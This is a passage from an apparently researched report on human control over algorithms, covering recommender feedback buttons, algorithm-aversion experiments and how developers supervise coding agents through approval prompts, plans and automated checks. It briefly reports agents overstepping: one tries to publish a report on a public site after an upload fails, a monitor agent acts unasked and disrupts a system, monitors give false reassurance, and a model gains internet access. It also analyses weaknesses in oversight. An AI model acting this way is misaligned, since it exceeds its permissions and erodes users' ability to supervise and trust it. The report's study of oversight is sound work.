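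YouTube doesn't publish the weights it gives to each signal, so this example uses an invented recommender. It adds 1 point to a topic's score for each video the user has watched and subtracts 5 for each one she rejects. If she has watched 40 storm videos and rejects one, the topic has 35 points and storm videos stay on her homepage. If she rejects ten, the score falls to −10 and storm videos disappear from the homepage. While she is watching a storm video, though, the recommender adds 100 points to the topic for the list beside the player. Even after ten rejections, the topic has 90 points there, and the list is still full of storm videos.

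### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a report for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on each video. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined what the button sent to YouTube: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the viewing history or, in a control group, nothing.

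The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, research assistants compared about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model classified the rest of the 163 million pairs. In the control group, about 2.3% of later recommendations were too similar to a rejected video.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) instead used programs to simulate users. Each program had its own Google account and watched 40 videos on one topic: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then repeated one action 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. For example, a program assigned to click "Not interested" looked on its homepage for a video on the topic, clicked the button, refreshed the page and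 looked again. Before and after the 40 actions, the researchers recorded what share of the top ten recommendations was on the topic.

| Action | Similar recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos the program disliked |
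| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The percentages from Mozilla's summary page, also titled *Does this button work?*, cover only pairs that the research assistants judged. If they held for all recommendations, a volunteer who would otherwise have seen 23 similar videos in every 1,000 would see about 13 with the best button and 20 with the worst.

### How both results can be right

The simulated users gave YouTube much more consistent feedback than the volunteers did. The 6,147 volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, on whatever topics annoyed them, and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. They may have watched more videos of the kind they had rejected. A simulated user repeatedly rejected videos on a single topic within hours, had no older history to outweigh those clicks, and watched nothing else in the meantime.

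The two studies also measured different parts of YouTube. Liu and colleagues' figure of 88% is for the homepage. In the list beside a playing video, none of the actions made a significant difference, probably because recommendations there depend more on the playing video than on anything the user did earlier. Mozilla's figures cover both places, and its report's chapter on the experiment, *Meager and inadequate*, also found that the buttons had more effect on the homepage.

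It is harder to explain why "Not interested" came last in one study and first in the other. Repetition may be part of the reason, if a single click is a weak signal but many clicks on one topic add up to a strong one. In Liu and colleagues' test of "Don't recommend channel", the blocked channels rarely came back, but other channels on the same topic still took up 16 to 24% of the homepage. Blocking a channel helps a volunteer more if most of their unwanted videos come from that channel.

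According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, a YouTube spokesperson objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the buttons, which block a particular video or channel, not an entire topic. This is a fair defence of the channel button, which in Mozilla's data cut the share of recommendations coming from a rejected video's channel from 0.4% to 0.1%. It is a weaker defence of "Not interested", which in Liu and colleagues' test reduced recommendations across whole topics, including videos from channels on which the programs had never clicked it.

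Liu and colleagues' results are less precise than they look in the table, because each combination of topic and action had only five simulated users and 50 homepage recommendations. Mozilla's volunteers had chosen to install a tool for studying YouTube's faults, so they may not be typical users. Both teams collected their data between December 2021 and August 2022. YouTube changes often, so its buttons may now work better or worse.

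### Buttons that people don't know about

Users also have to know that a control exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and adjusted the results to match the age and sex of YouTube's users. About 94% knew of the "Dislike" button, but 44% did not know of "Not interested", and only 35% knew of "Don't recommend channel". Among people who had received unwanted recommendations, most of those who knew of these last two controls had used them.

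YouTube keeps both buttons in a three-dot menu. Mozilla's extension replaced two or more clicks with one, and volunteers who had it gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those without it. That difference could have been due to chance, because a few people clicked very often. When the researchers left out the heaviest users, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was statistically significant.

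Even a prominent button only lets a user reject an unwanted video after she has seen it, which is little help if she finds the video traumatic. Mozilla recommended tools that would let people tell YouTube in advance what they want.

### Twitter users who tried to steer the feed

People also try to influence a feed through what they post and share. Griffin's *Do users control the algorithms?* summarises a 2019 study of tweets about "the Twitter algorithm", which he wrote with Jenna Burrell, Zoe Kahn and Anne Jonas. Some users complained that the algorithm was unfair, especially to conservatives. Others tried to control it for various reasons, which the researchers often found well justified. Burrell later wrote that users' tactics were more about building a community than reaching as many people as possible.

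This kind of control affects other people. If 500 users agree to reply to one another's posts so that the feed shows those posts more widely, they might be helping a small charity get noticed or spreading a false rumour to thousands of people, and the algorithm may be unable to distinguish the two. Burrell and her co-authors therefore asked for clearer definitions of legitimate and illegitimate control, and for more support for users who want to make choices as a group. A "Not interested" button raises few such questions because it mainly changes the feed of the person who clicks it, but it gives a community no way to act together.

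### A forecast that people may adjust

Being able to change an algorithm's output, even slightly, can make people more willing to use it. Earlier experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people often chose a forecasting algorithm until they saw it make mistakes, then preferred human forecasts even after watching the algorithm do better. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

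In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could alter its forecasts. In their first experiment, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict how the student had ranked, from 0 to 100, on a maths test. Participants earned more money for more accurate forecasts, and they could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 points on average.

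Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept all its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. People who had these options made more accurate forecasts and earned more, because more of them used the model.

The second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied how far people could move each forecast:

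| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by only one-fifth as much did not detectably change how many of them chose the model. A person who can move a forecast by 2 points has very little power over a model that is typically off by 17.5 points. If the model predicts that a student will rank 60 and the student ranks 80, that person can reduce the error from 20 points to 18 at most.

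The third experiment let 818 people try a method before choosing one. For ten forecasts, some had to use the model unchanged, some could adjust it by up to 10 points, and some could adjust it freely. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied, about equally so with or without the limit, and came to think better of the model compared with themselves. Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it that way. Part of this gap may have arisen because people in the latter group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how inaccurate their forecasts were.

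In those last ten forecasts, people who adjusted the model within the 10-point limit were off by 17.9 points on average, about the same as people who left it unchanged. People who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and people who ignored it by 24.5.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested the same idea with a different task, forecasting how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. 74% of participants chose a model they could adjust by up to 50 bicycles, compared with 51% who chose one they could not change. This supports the main finding but doesn't test whether a tiny adjustment is enough, because 50 is a big adjustment when average demand is 190.

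Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how the model used the temperature, the time of day and its other inputs. The graphs did not significantly change how many participants chose the model. The sample of 280 was too small to detect a slight effect, and participants saw the graphs only once. Still, participants responded more to being able to change the forecast than to seeing how the model produced it.

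### Control over how the model is built

People can also influence a model while it is being made. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared giving people a say in how a model's predictions are used ("outcome control") with giving them a say in how it is trained ("process control"). Letting people choose the training algorithm made them more willing to use the model, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving them both outcome and process control did not make them more willing than giving them just one.

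Cheng and Chouldechova only partly replicated the earlier experiments on outcome control. They recruited participants through two online services and warned that such results can be difficult to reproduce. Bohlen and colleagues' later success makes it more likely that the effect of adjustment is real, but its size probably depends on the task and the participants.

How much people like a control may have little to do with how much power it gives them. In the landline example, a bank could fix the fault for every applicant by removing landlines from the model's inputs. Choosing a different training algorithm might leave the fault in place, since the new model would learn from the same data. Yet in Cheng and Chouldechova's experiment, choosing the training algorithm was the kind of process control that made people more willing to use a model.

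### Sliders that did not work

Kristen Vaccaro and co-authors took this further in *The illusion of control* (2018) by testing settings that did not work as described. (She is not the Vaccaro whose reviews of human–AI combinations an earlier section covered.) Participants browsed a Twitter feed with a slider that supposedly set how popular the posts should be. For some participants, the slider put posts in random order, but they were still more satisfied with the feed than people who had no slider. When a post did not fit the setting, participants readily found reasons to think it did.

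The effect now looks much smaller than it did then. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), which Vaccaro also worked on, describes a similar experiment on 762 people drawn from a random sample of American adults. The fake slider increased satisfaction only slightly, and the researchers found the same small effect in a follow-up with 123 Twitter users.

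Hsu and colleagues also tested why a fake control might please people. Users might expect the slider to help and so notice the posts that fit. They might enjoy clicking something and seeing a change, or like having the option even if they never use it. A random feed might also be better because it can show more varied posts. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, which the researchers took as support for the first explanation. That is plausible, but participants chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have been easier to please.

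*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* also suggests that people don't easily mistake having a choice for having control. In its 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted.

Misleading controls exist outside laboratories. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a Facebook setting that appeared to restrict data to "Friends Only" while Facebook still shared the data with apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. More often, platforms offer vague settings, such as an option to see fewer posts similar to a given one, and seldom explain exactly what the settings do or give users an easy way to check.

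### What satisfaction can and cannot show

Satisfaction with a control is therefore weak evidence that it works. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts by at most 10 points were about as satisfied as people who could adjust them freely. If satisfaction rises slightly after a platform adds a slider, the slider may be giving people the posts they asked for, or they may just expect it to.

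Dissatisfaction is not much better as evidence. Many of the 2,758 people Mozilla also surveyed felt that YouTube's buttons changed nothing. Every button in its experiment had at least a small effect, so Mozilla's summary page overstates the results when it says these people were right. But an individual user could hardly have noticed some of the effects. For example, a drop from 23 to 20 similar videos in every 1,000 recommendations is smaller than the typical chance variation of about five.

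Users had some sense of which buttons were better. In Liu and colleagues' survey, people who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" highest, at 4.1 out of 5, followed by deleting videos from the history, at 3.8. These were also the two most effective actions in Mozilla's experiment. But measuring how much each button did required random assignment or groups of identical simulated users. A platform could measure this by ignoring a small random share of clicks and comparing the feeds, though some users would then have a button that does nothing.

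### When a small adjustment is worth having

People's limited control over a forecast may not matter if it persuades them to use a better one. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Massey says companies had refused to use hiring models that he was sure would give them better advice than their intuition. He argues that people tend to make forecasts worse when they adjust them, so they should have only as much control as it takes to persuade them to use the model. Simmons says that people who won't follow an algorithm completely may follow it 99% of the way.

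Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can reduce the average error even if their changes make the forecasts worse, because more people then use the model. Suppose the model is off by 18 points on average and people by 25. If 47% of people accept the model unchanged and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 0.47 × 18 + 0.53 × 25 = 21.7. Now suppose that letting people move the forecasts by up to 2 points raises the share who use the model to 68%, and that their changes add half a point to its error. The average falls to 0.68 × 18.5 + 0.32 × 25 = 20.6. Even if every change made the forecast worse by the full 2 points, the average would be 21.6, slightly lower than without adjustments.

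An employer could reduce the error to 18 by making everyone use the model unchanged, though Massey expects that staff would revolt. People also don't always make forecasts worse. In Bohlen and colleagues' study, 68 of the 280 participants forecast more accurately than the model, and all but one of those 68 had been able to see its predictions. As with the professionals' overrides described earlier, the value of an adjustment depends on whether the person has information that the model lacks.

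The argument for small adjustments also assumes that the model is sound. If the model develops a fault, small adjustments are not enough to correct it. Suppose the bank lets its loan officers move any score by up to 2 points. An officer who sees a good payslip can raise an applicant without a landline from 57 to 59, but the bank will still refuse him. Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment also suggests that being allowed to adjust a model's output may make people trust the model more.

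## How do people supervise AI agents that act on their behalf?

An AI agent can change files, run programs and send messages in its user's name, whereas a recommender only chooses what a viewer sees next. One instruction to an agent may set off dozens of actions. The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents are most common. Software engineering accounted for almost half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

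### A coding agent's working cycle

Suppose a programmer at the bank asks a coding agent to remove landline numbers from the lending model's inputs. The agent's language model proposes an action, such as opening the file that lists the inputs. A program around the language model carries out the action and returns the result, which the language model uses to propose the next one. The agent might search for every mention of landlines, edit six files, refit the lending model and run some tests. The cycle repeats until the language model signals that the task is finished or the programmer stops it.

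She can step in at five points:

| When | What she can do | What this might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | Restrict the agent to one folder, with no access to customers' records | Damage to those records, even if she isn't watching |
| When the agent proposes a plan | Correct or reject it | Dropping mobile numbers as well |
| Before an action | Refuse an approval prompt | A command that deletes last year's loan data |
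| While the agent works | Interrupt it | An hour spent rewriting an unrelated report |
| When it has finished | Read the changed code and test it | A new model that still uses landlines under another name |

Approval prompts put her in the loop, while the power to interrupt puts her on it.

Reviewing the finished code is not enough by itself, because the code would look the same even if the agent had opened a file of passwords or deleted records outside the project.

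Vendors choose which of these controls are on by default. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read files freely but needed the user's approval to edit them or run commands. It could write only to the folder where it was started. Anthropic has since changed the default for approvals.

### How experienced developers work with agents

Some people accept an agent's code without reading it, a practice known as vibe coding. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) asked whether experienced developers do this. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience.

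Eleven of the 13 developers controlled the design of what they were building, and the other two were only fixing bugs. Most of the eleven wrote the plan themselves, while the others revised the agent's draft or had the agent polish theirs. Nine developers, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three who were doing unfamiliar tasks did not always read the code, but they monitored the agent's choices and checked whether the program worked. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. In the survey, developers said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time.

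Huang and colleagues conclude that experienced developers control their agents. Their evidence shows that these developers worked hard to stay in control, but not how many of the agents' mistakes they caught. People may also read an agent's output more carefully when a researcher is watching. The researchers sent survey invitations to 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Only 249 responded, so the results come mainly from enthusiasts.

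In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 frequent users of coding agents, 12 of whom also worked at Microsoft. They found that developers set limits beforehand, worked out plans with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. But developers found agents' code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. The researchers concluded that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

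Passing tests are good evidence that an agent's changes are correct only if the tests would catch the faults. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes an agent makes are faulty, and the tests catch 14 of these without rejecting any good ones. Of the 86 changes that pass, 6 are faulty, or 7%. Now suppose the agent also wrote the tests, with the same misunderstanding that caused the faults, so they catch only 4 faulty changes. Then 96 changes pass and 16 of those are faulty, or 17%, but the developer still sees only that the tests passed.

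Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied how these activities fit together. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to diagram how they supervised the agent. The researchers adapted an older framework by Sheridan, based on autopilots and industrial robots, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns for next time. Their version for coding agents has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand and update reusable assets, such as saved instructions.

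The new framework puts teaching after reviewing, whereas Sheridan's puts it second. This order makes sense for an agent that can start from a rough request, because the developer may not know what she needed to explain until she sees what it did. Park and colleagues also read developers' discussions on Reddit and found people putting more of their effort into planning, saving guidance they would otherwise repeat, and getting other agents to do some of the supervising.

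The participants saw Sheridan's framework before drawing their diagrams, which may have made the diagrams resemble it. The new framework also describes how people organise supervision, but not how well it works. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents require more than a human in the loop, and treat auditing, monitoring and steering as the key practices.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

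Developers who read an agent's code carefully may still pay little attention to its approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference could be due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate real one.

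Developers were most casual about letting agents use the internet or connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. They were most careful about letting agents read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved this without close review.

Giving an agent more freedom can be sensible if it works on a copy of a project and can't reach anything valuable, because few of its actions can then do much harm. If people gave agents freedom on this basis, those who gave the most would have the best safeguards. Wu and colleagues found no significant link between autonomy and the use of any safeguard. They also found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less review.

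Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It may partly reflect how people fill in surveys, since someone who readily ticks boxes would report both more incidents and more careless approvals. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that publicity about incidents will make people read prompts.

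Most developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their usual reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. Developers therefore get more practice at correcting the agent's direction than at stopping risky commands. This doesn't show that they ignore danger, since misunderstandings are probably much more common than dangerous commands.

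Although 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents produce. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and security explained only 2%.

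Wu and colleagues relied on people's descriptions of their own habits and didn't try to recruit a representative sample. They also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly.

### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic can directly measure some of how people supervise Claude Code, because it records how they use it. The data cover only Anthropic's own product, and its own models did much of the classifying. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action automatically approved in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that share had risen to more than 40%. Over roughly the same range, users also interrupted the agent more often, going from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

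Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same increase in interruptions as slight. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data also cover only people who had signed up within the previous few months, so those who reached 750 sessions were very heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

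People often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In Anthropic's data, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares apply to experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns (0.32 × 9%).

Independent data show that people correct agents far more often, mostly after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model classified these responses, and developers who publish their logs may be more careful than others.

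In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. Developers corrected the agent about as often in these sessions as in the others, so they were still supervising it. Frequent correction is mixed evidence of control, because it shows that people notice problems and can demand changes, but also that the agent often fails to do what they want.

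People also miss some problems. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of code in sessions where agents wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but one explanation is that users mostly correct problems they can see, such as a missing button on a page, and a security weakness may not affect how the page works.

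An agent can also stop and ask for guidance. Anthropic reported that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with agents asking questions in only about 3% of turns. The two groups studied different users, and it isn't clear why their results disagree. Stopping to ask helps only if the agent does it when the user would have wanted a say.

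### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how users and Claude Code divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude Code took about ten actions per user message.

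These percentages weight all decisions equally. Suppose the bank's programmer decides to tidy up old files, picks the first project and decides when the work is done. The agent chooses only the command that deletes the files. The programmer has made three of the four decisions, but if the command deletes the wrong folder, the agent's decision matters most.

A good plan also doesn't determine what an agent will do when a step fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. Nobody reading the original request would have had reason to object, but when the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

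Control through planning also depends on how well the user understands the task. In Anthropic's data, 15% of novices' sessions ended in success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. The ratings measured knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script must enforce could count as an expert without being a programmer. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went smoothly. Anthropic also could not see whether the code was useful afterwards.

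### Approval prompts and habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people still read the commands. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Out of 1,000 commands, she might refuse one that is dangerous and 29 that are unnecessary, and so approve 97%. A user who refused 30 at random would have the same rate.

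Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, change the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

These results come from an artificial setting, where the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, though not what it measured, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue because, unless the research company chose the moment at random, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from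 the start.

Real danger is also probably much rarer than one command per session. That could make people even less alert, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about watching a process in which little happens. But a developer may look harder at a command that could delete her own work. So the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands in their jobs, but it is good evidence that a person who is formally in the loop can still approve a clearly dangerous command.

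Reading 100 approval prompts properly, at one minute each, would take an hour and forty minutes, and nearly all of that time would go on harmless commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or used a mode that skips approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

People probably respond differently to plans because plans are easier to judge. A plan arrives before any work has been wasted, describes the whole task in ordinary language and concerns things the user already has opinions about. A prompt may show only a line of code whose effects the user would have to work out. The 39% suggests that users were reading the plans, but it doesn't show that they rejected the right ones, and rejecting a plan can simply mean asking for a refinement.

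Anthropic has an interest in this because it sells the agent and says that users who see fewer prompts get more done. Wu and colleagues' survey gives some independent support, since most of the careful code reviewers in it also admitted approving some actions without much review.

### When software approves the actions

Anthropic used its results to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. Since August 14, 2026, the check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The check allows actions that seem safe and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code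 goes back to asking the user for approval.

When Anthropic ran the check on the same 1,053 planted commands that the testers had seen, it blocked 937. The testers had refused only six of the commands that the check let through, so adding a person would have raised the total to 943 and the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own setting and may have used the two for different tasks.

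Whether the new default moves control from users to Anthropic depends on how they handled approval prompts before. A user who read the prompts loses the chance to judge each action before it happens. One who clicked through them could stop a command but seldom knew when to, so she had little control to lose. Her files may now be safer, but their protection depends on Anthropic's view of what counts as risky.

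Anthropic has gained considerable control. It writes the check's rules, can revise them for all its users, and has data on the check's performance that no single customer could collect. While the check is running, Anthropic also sets aside any user rules broad enough to let any command through. It now supplies both the agent and the check on it, much as naviHealth supplied insurers with both predictions and the staff who applied them.

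Users can opt out by changing the setting with a keystroke, and an administrator can turn the check off or choose the default for everyone in an organisation. Organisations can also add actions that the check must never allow. If the check always refuses an action, users can run the command themselves. Knowing when to use these controls is harder, because users see what the check blocks but may not notice what it wrongly allows.

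So control over individual actions has shifted to Anthropic by default, although users can take it back. Responsibility has shifted less, since Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users have to recognise those cases themselves, after the check has handled most of the others.

In a company, the person who can take back control from an agent may be an administrator rather than the developer using it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore starts its list of questions for organisations by asking which permission setting is the default for each group of staff, and who may change it. It also warns that organisations that put their standards in the agent's instruction file "have documented an intention". An instruction to leave customers' records alone, for example, works only if the agent follows it, while blocking the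 agent's access to the records protects them even if it doesn't.

### Controlling releases without reading code

Limits and plans matter even more to someone who can't read code. An earlier section described a woman who built a healthcare practice's software with agents. She could not have judged most commands in an approval prompt. Ferris and Bonilla used two interviews with her and six months of project records to work out what she controlled.

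She approved or revised the agent's approach before it wrote anything. A separate agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the code. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without showing them each other's answers. Agents could propose lessons for later work, but a lesson took effect only if she approved it.

She had handed over the programming and most of the technical review but kept the decisions with lasting effects, including approval of every release. This gave her real control over releases she could check herself.

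She relied on monitors to report what she couldn't see, and some of them misled her. Some gave false reassurance about backups and audits, as an earlier section described. Another mistook legitimate, long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the system. This mistake would have caused only a false alarm if the monitor had been limited to sending her messages, but it could act without asking her.

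Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve this problem. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same faults. The agents that reviewed her code belonged to the same family of models as the agent that wrote it, so Ferris and Bonilla warn that they may have overlooked the same faults it did.

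The researchers also compared her checks with four outside lists of security concerns and requirements that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. Her checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is impressive for someone with no training, but it doesn't show that the checks worked. The lists are also public, so the models may have learned from them.

### Has control moved, or has it thinned?

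On one view, developers who no longer read every command still control their agents at other points, by arguing about plans, correcting results and keeping agents away from valuable data. Anthropic similarly argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

There is fairly good evidence that people are shifting their supervision to planning. Huang and colleagues observed this shift, Park and colleagues found that developers concentrate their effort on planning, and Anthropic's users reject plans far more often than commands. The evidence is strongest for people who know the work well. It is less reassuring for people who let an agent write programs they don't understand, since the students in an earlier section who used an agent could explain less of their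 own code.

The evidence for a move to limits on agents' access is weaker, though such limits could be effective. Suppose an agent proposes 20 dangerous commands in a year, and its user stops 3 of them (15%) and lets 17 through. If she restricts its access so that 15 of the 20 can't do any harm, only 5 dangerous commands remain, and at the same rate she lets about 4 through. The restrictions help far more than any likely improvement in her attention. But they only work if the agent can't get around them, and one of the incidents at OpenAI in 2026 involved a model that had gained access to the internet.

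Many people who stop reading prompts don't limit what their agents can access. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% said they set such limits, but those who gave agents the most freedom were no more likely to do so. If people were replacing prompts with limits, that group should have set them more often. In Anthropic's data from its public interface, people also seemed less involved in complex tasks. They had some part in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, and the company says these estimates are probably too high.

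Experienced developers now control what an agent builds mostly through planning and review. Many users have less control over what an agent does while it works, and often either a vendor's check has replaced their attention or nothing has. They may also be unable to find out later what they missed, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

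## Which rules and working arrangements keep people in control?

Lawmakers often respond to the fear of losing control over algorithms by requiring a person somewhere in the process. Such a rule may give that person the power to change a decision or help them know when it needs changing, but it may also do neither.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the builder, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to override any output and stop the system safely. They must also be able to understand its limits, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias.

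An inspector can check a stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to check whether overseers are aware of automation bias, and those who are aware of it may still not resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains a challenge to define when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. Article 14 therefore does more to give overseers the power to intervene than the knowledge to do it well. Its most concrete requirement is that two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

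Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in certain areas, which National Law Review lists as including employment, education and credit assessment. It will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

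Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank that launches a lending model in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting Article 14 if it didn't significantly change the design, though banking rules would still apply. An unchanged model can develop faults as the world changes, which is how the landline fault in the first section arose.

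The Omnibus also rewrote the duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

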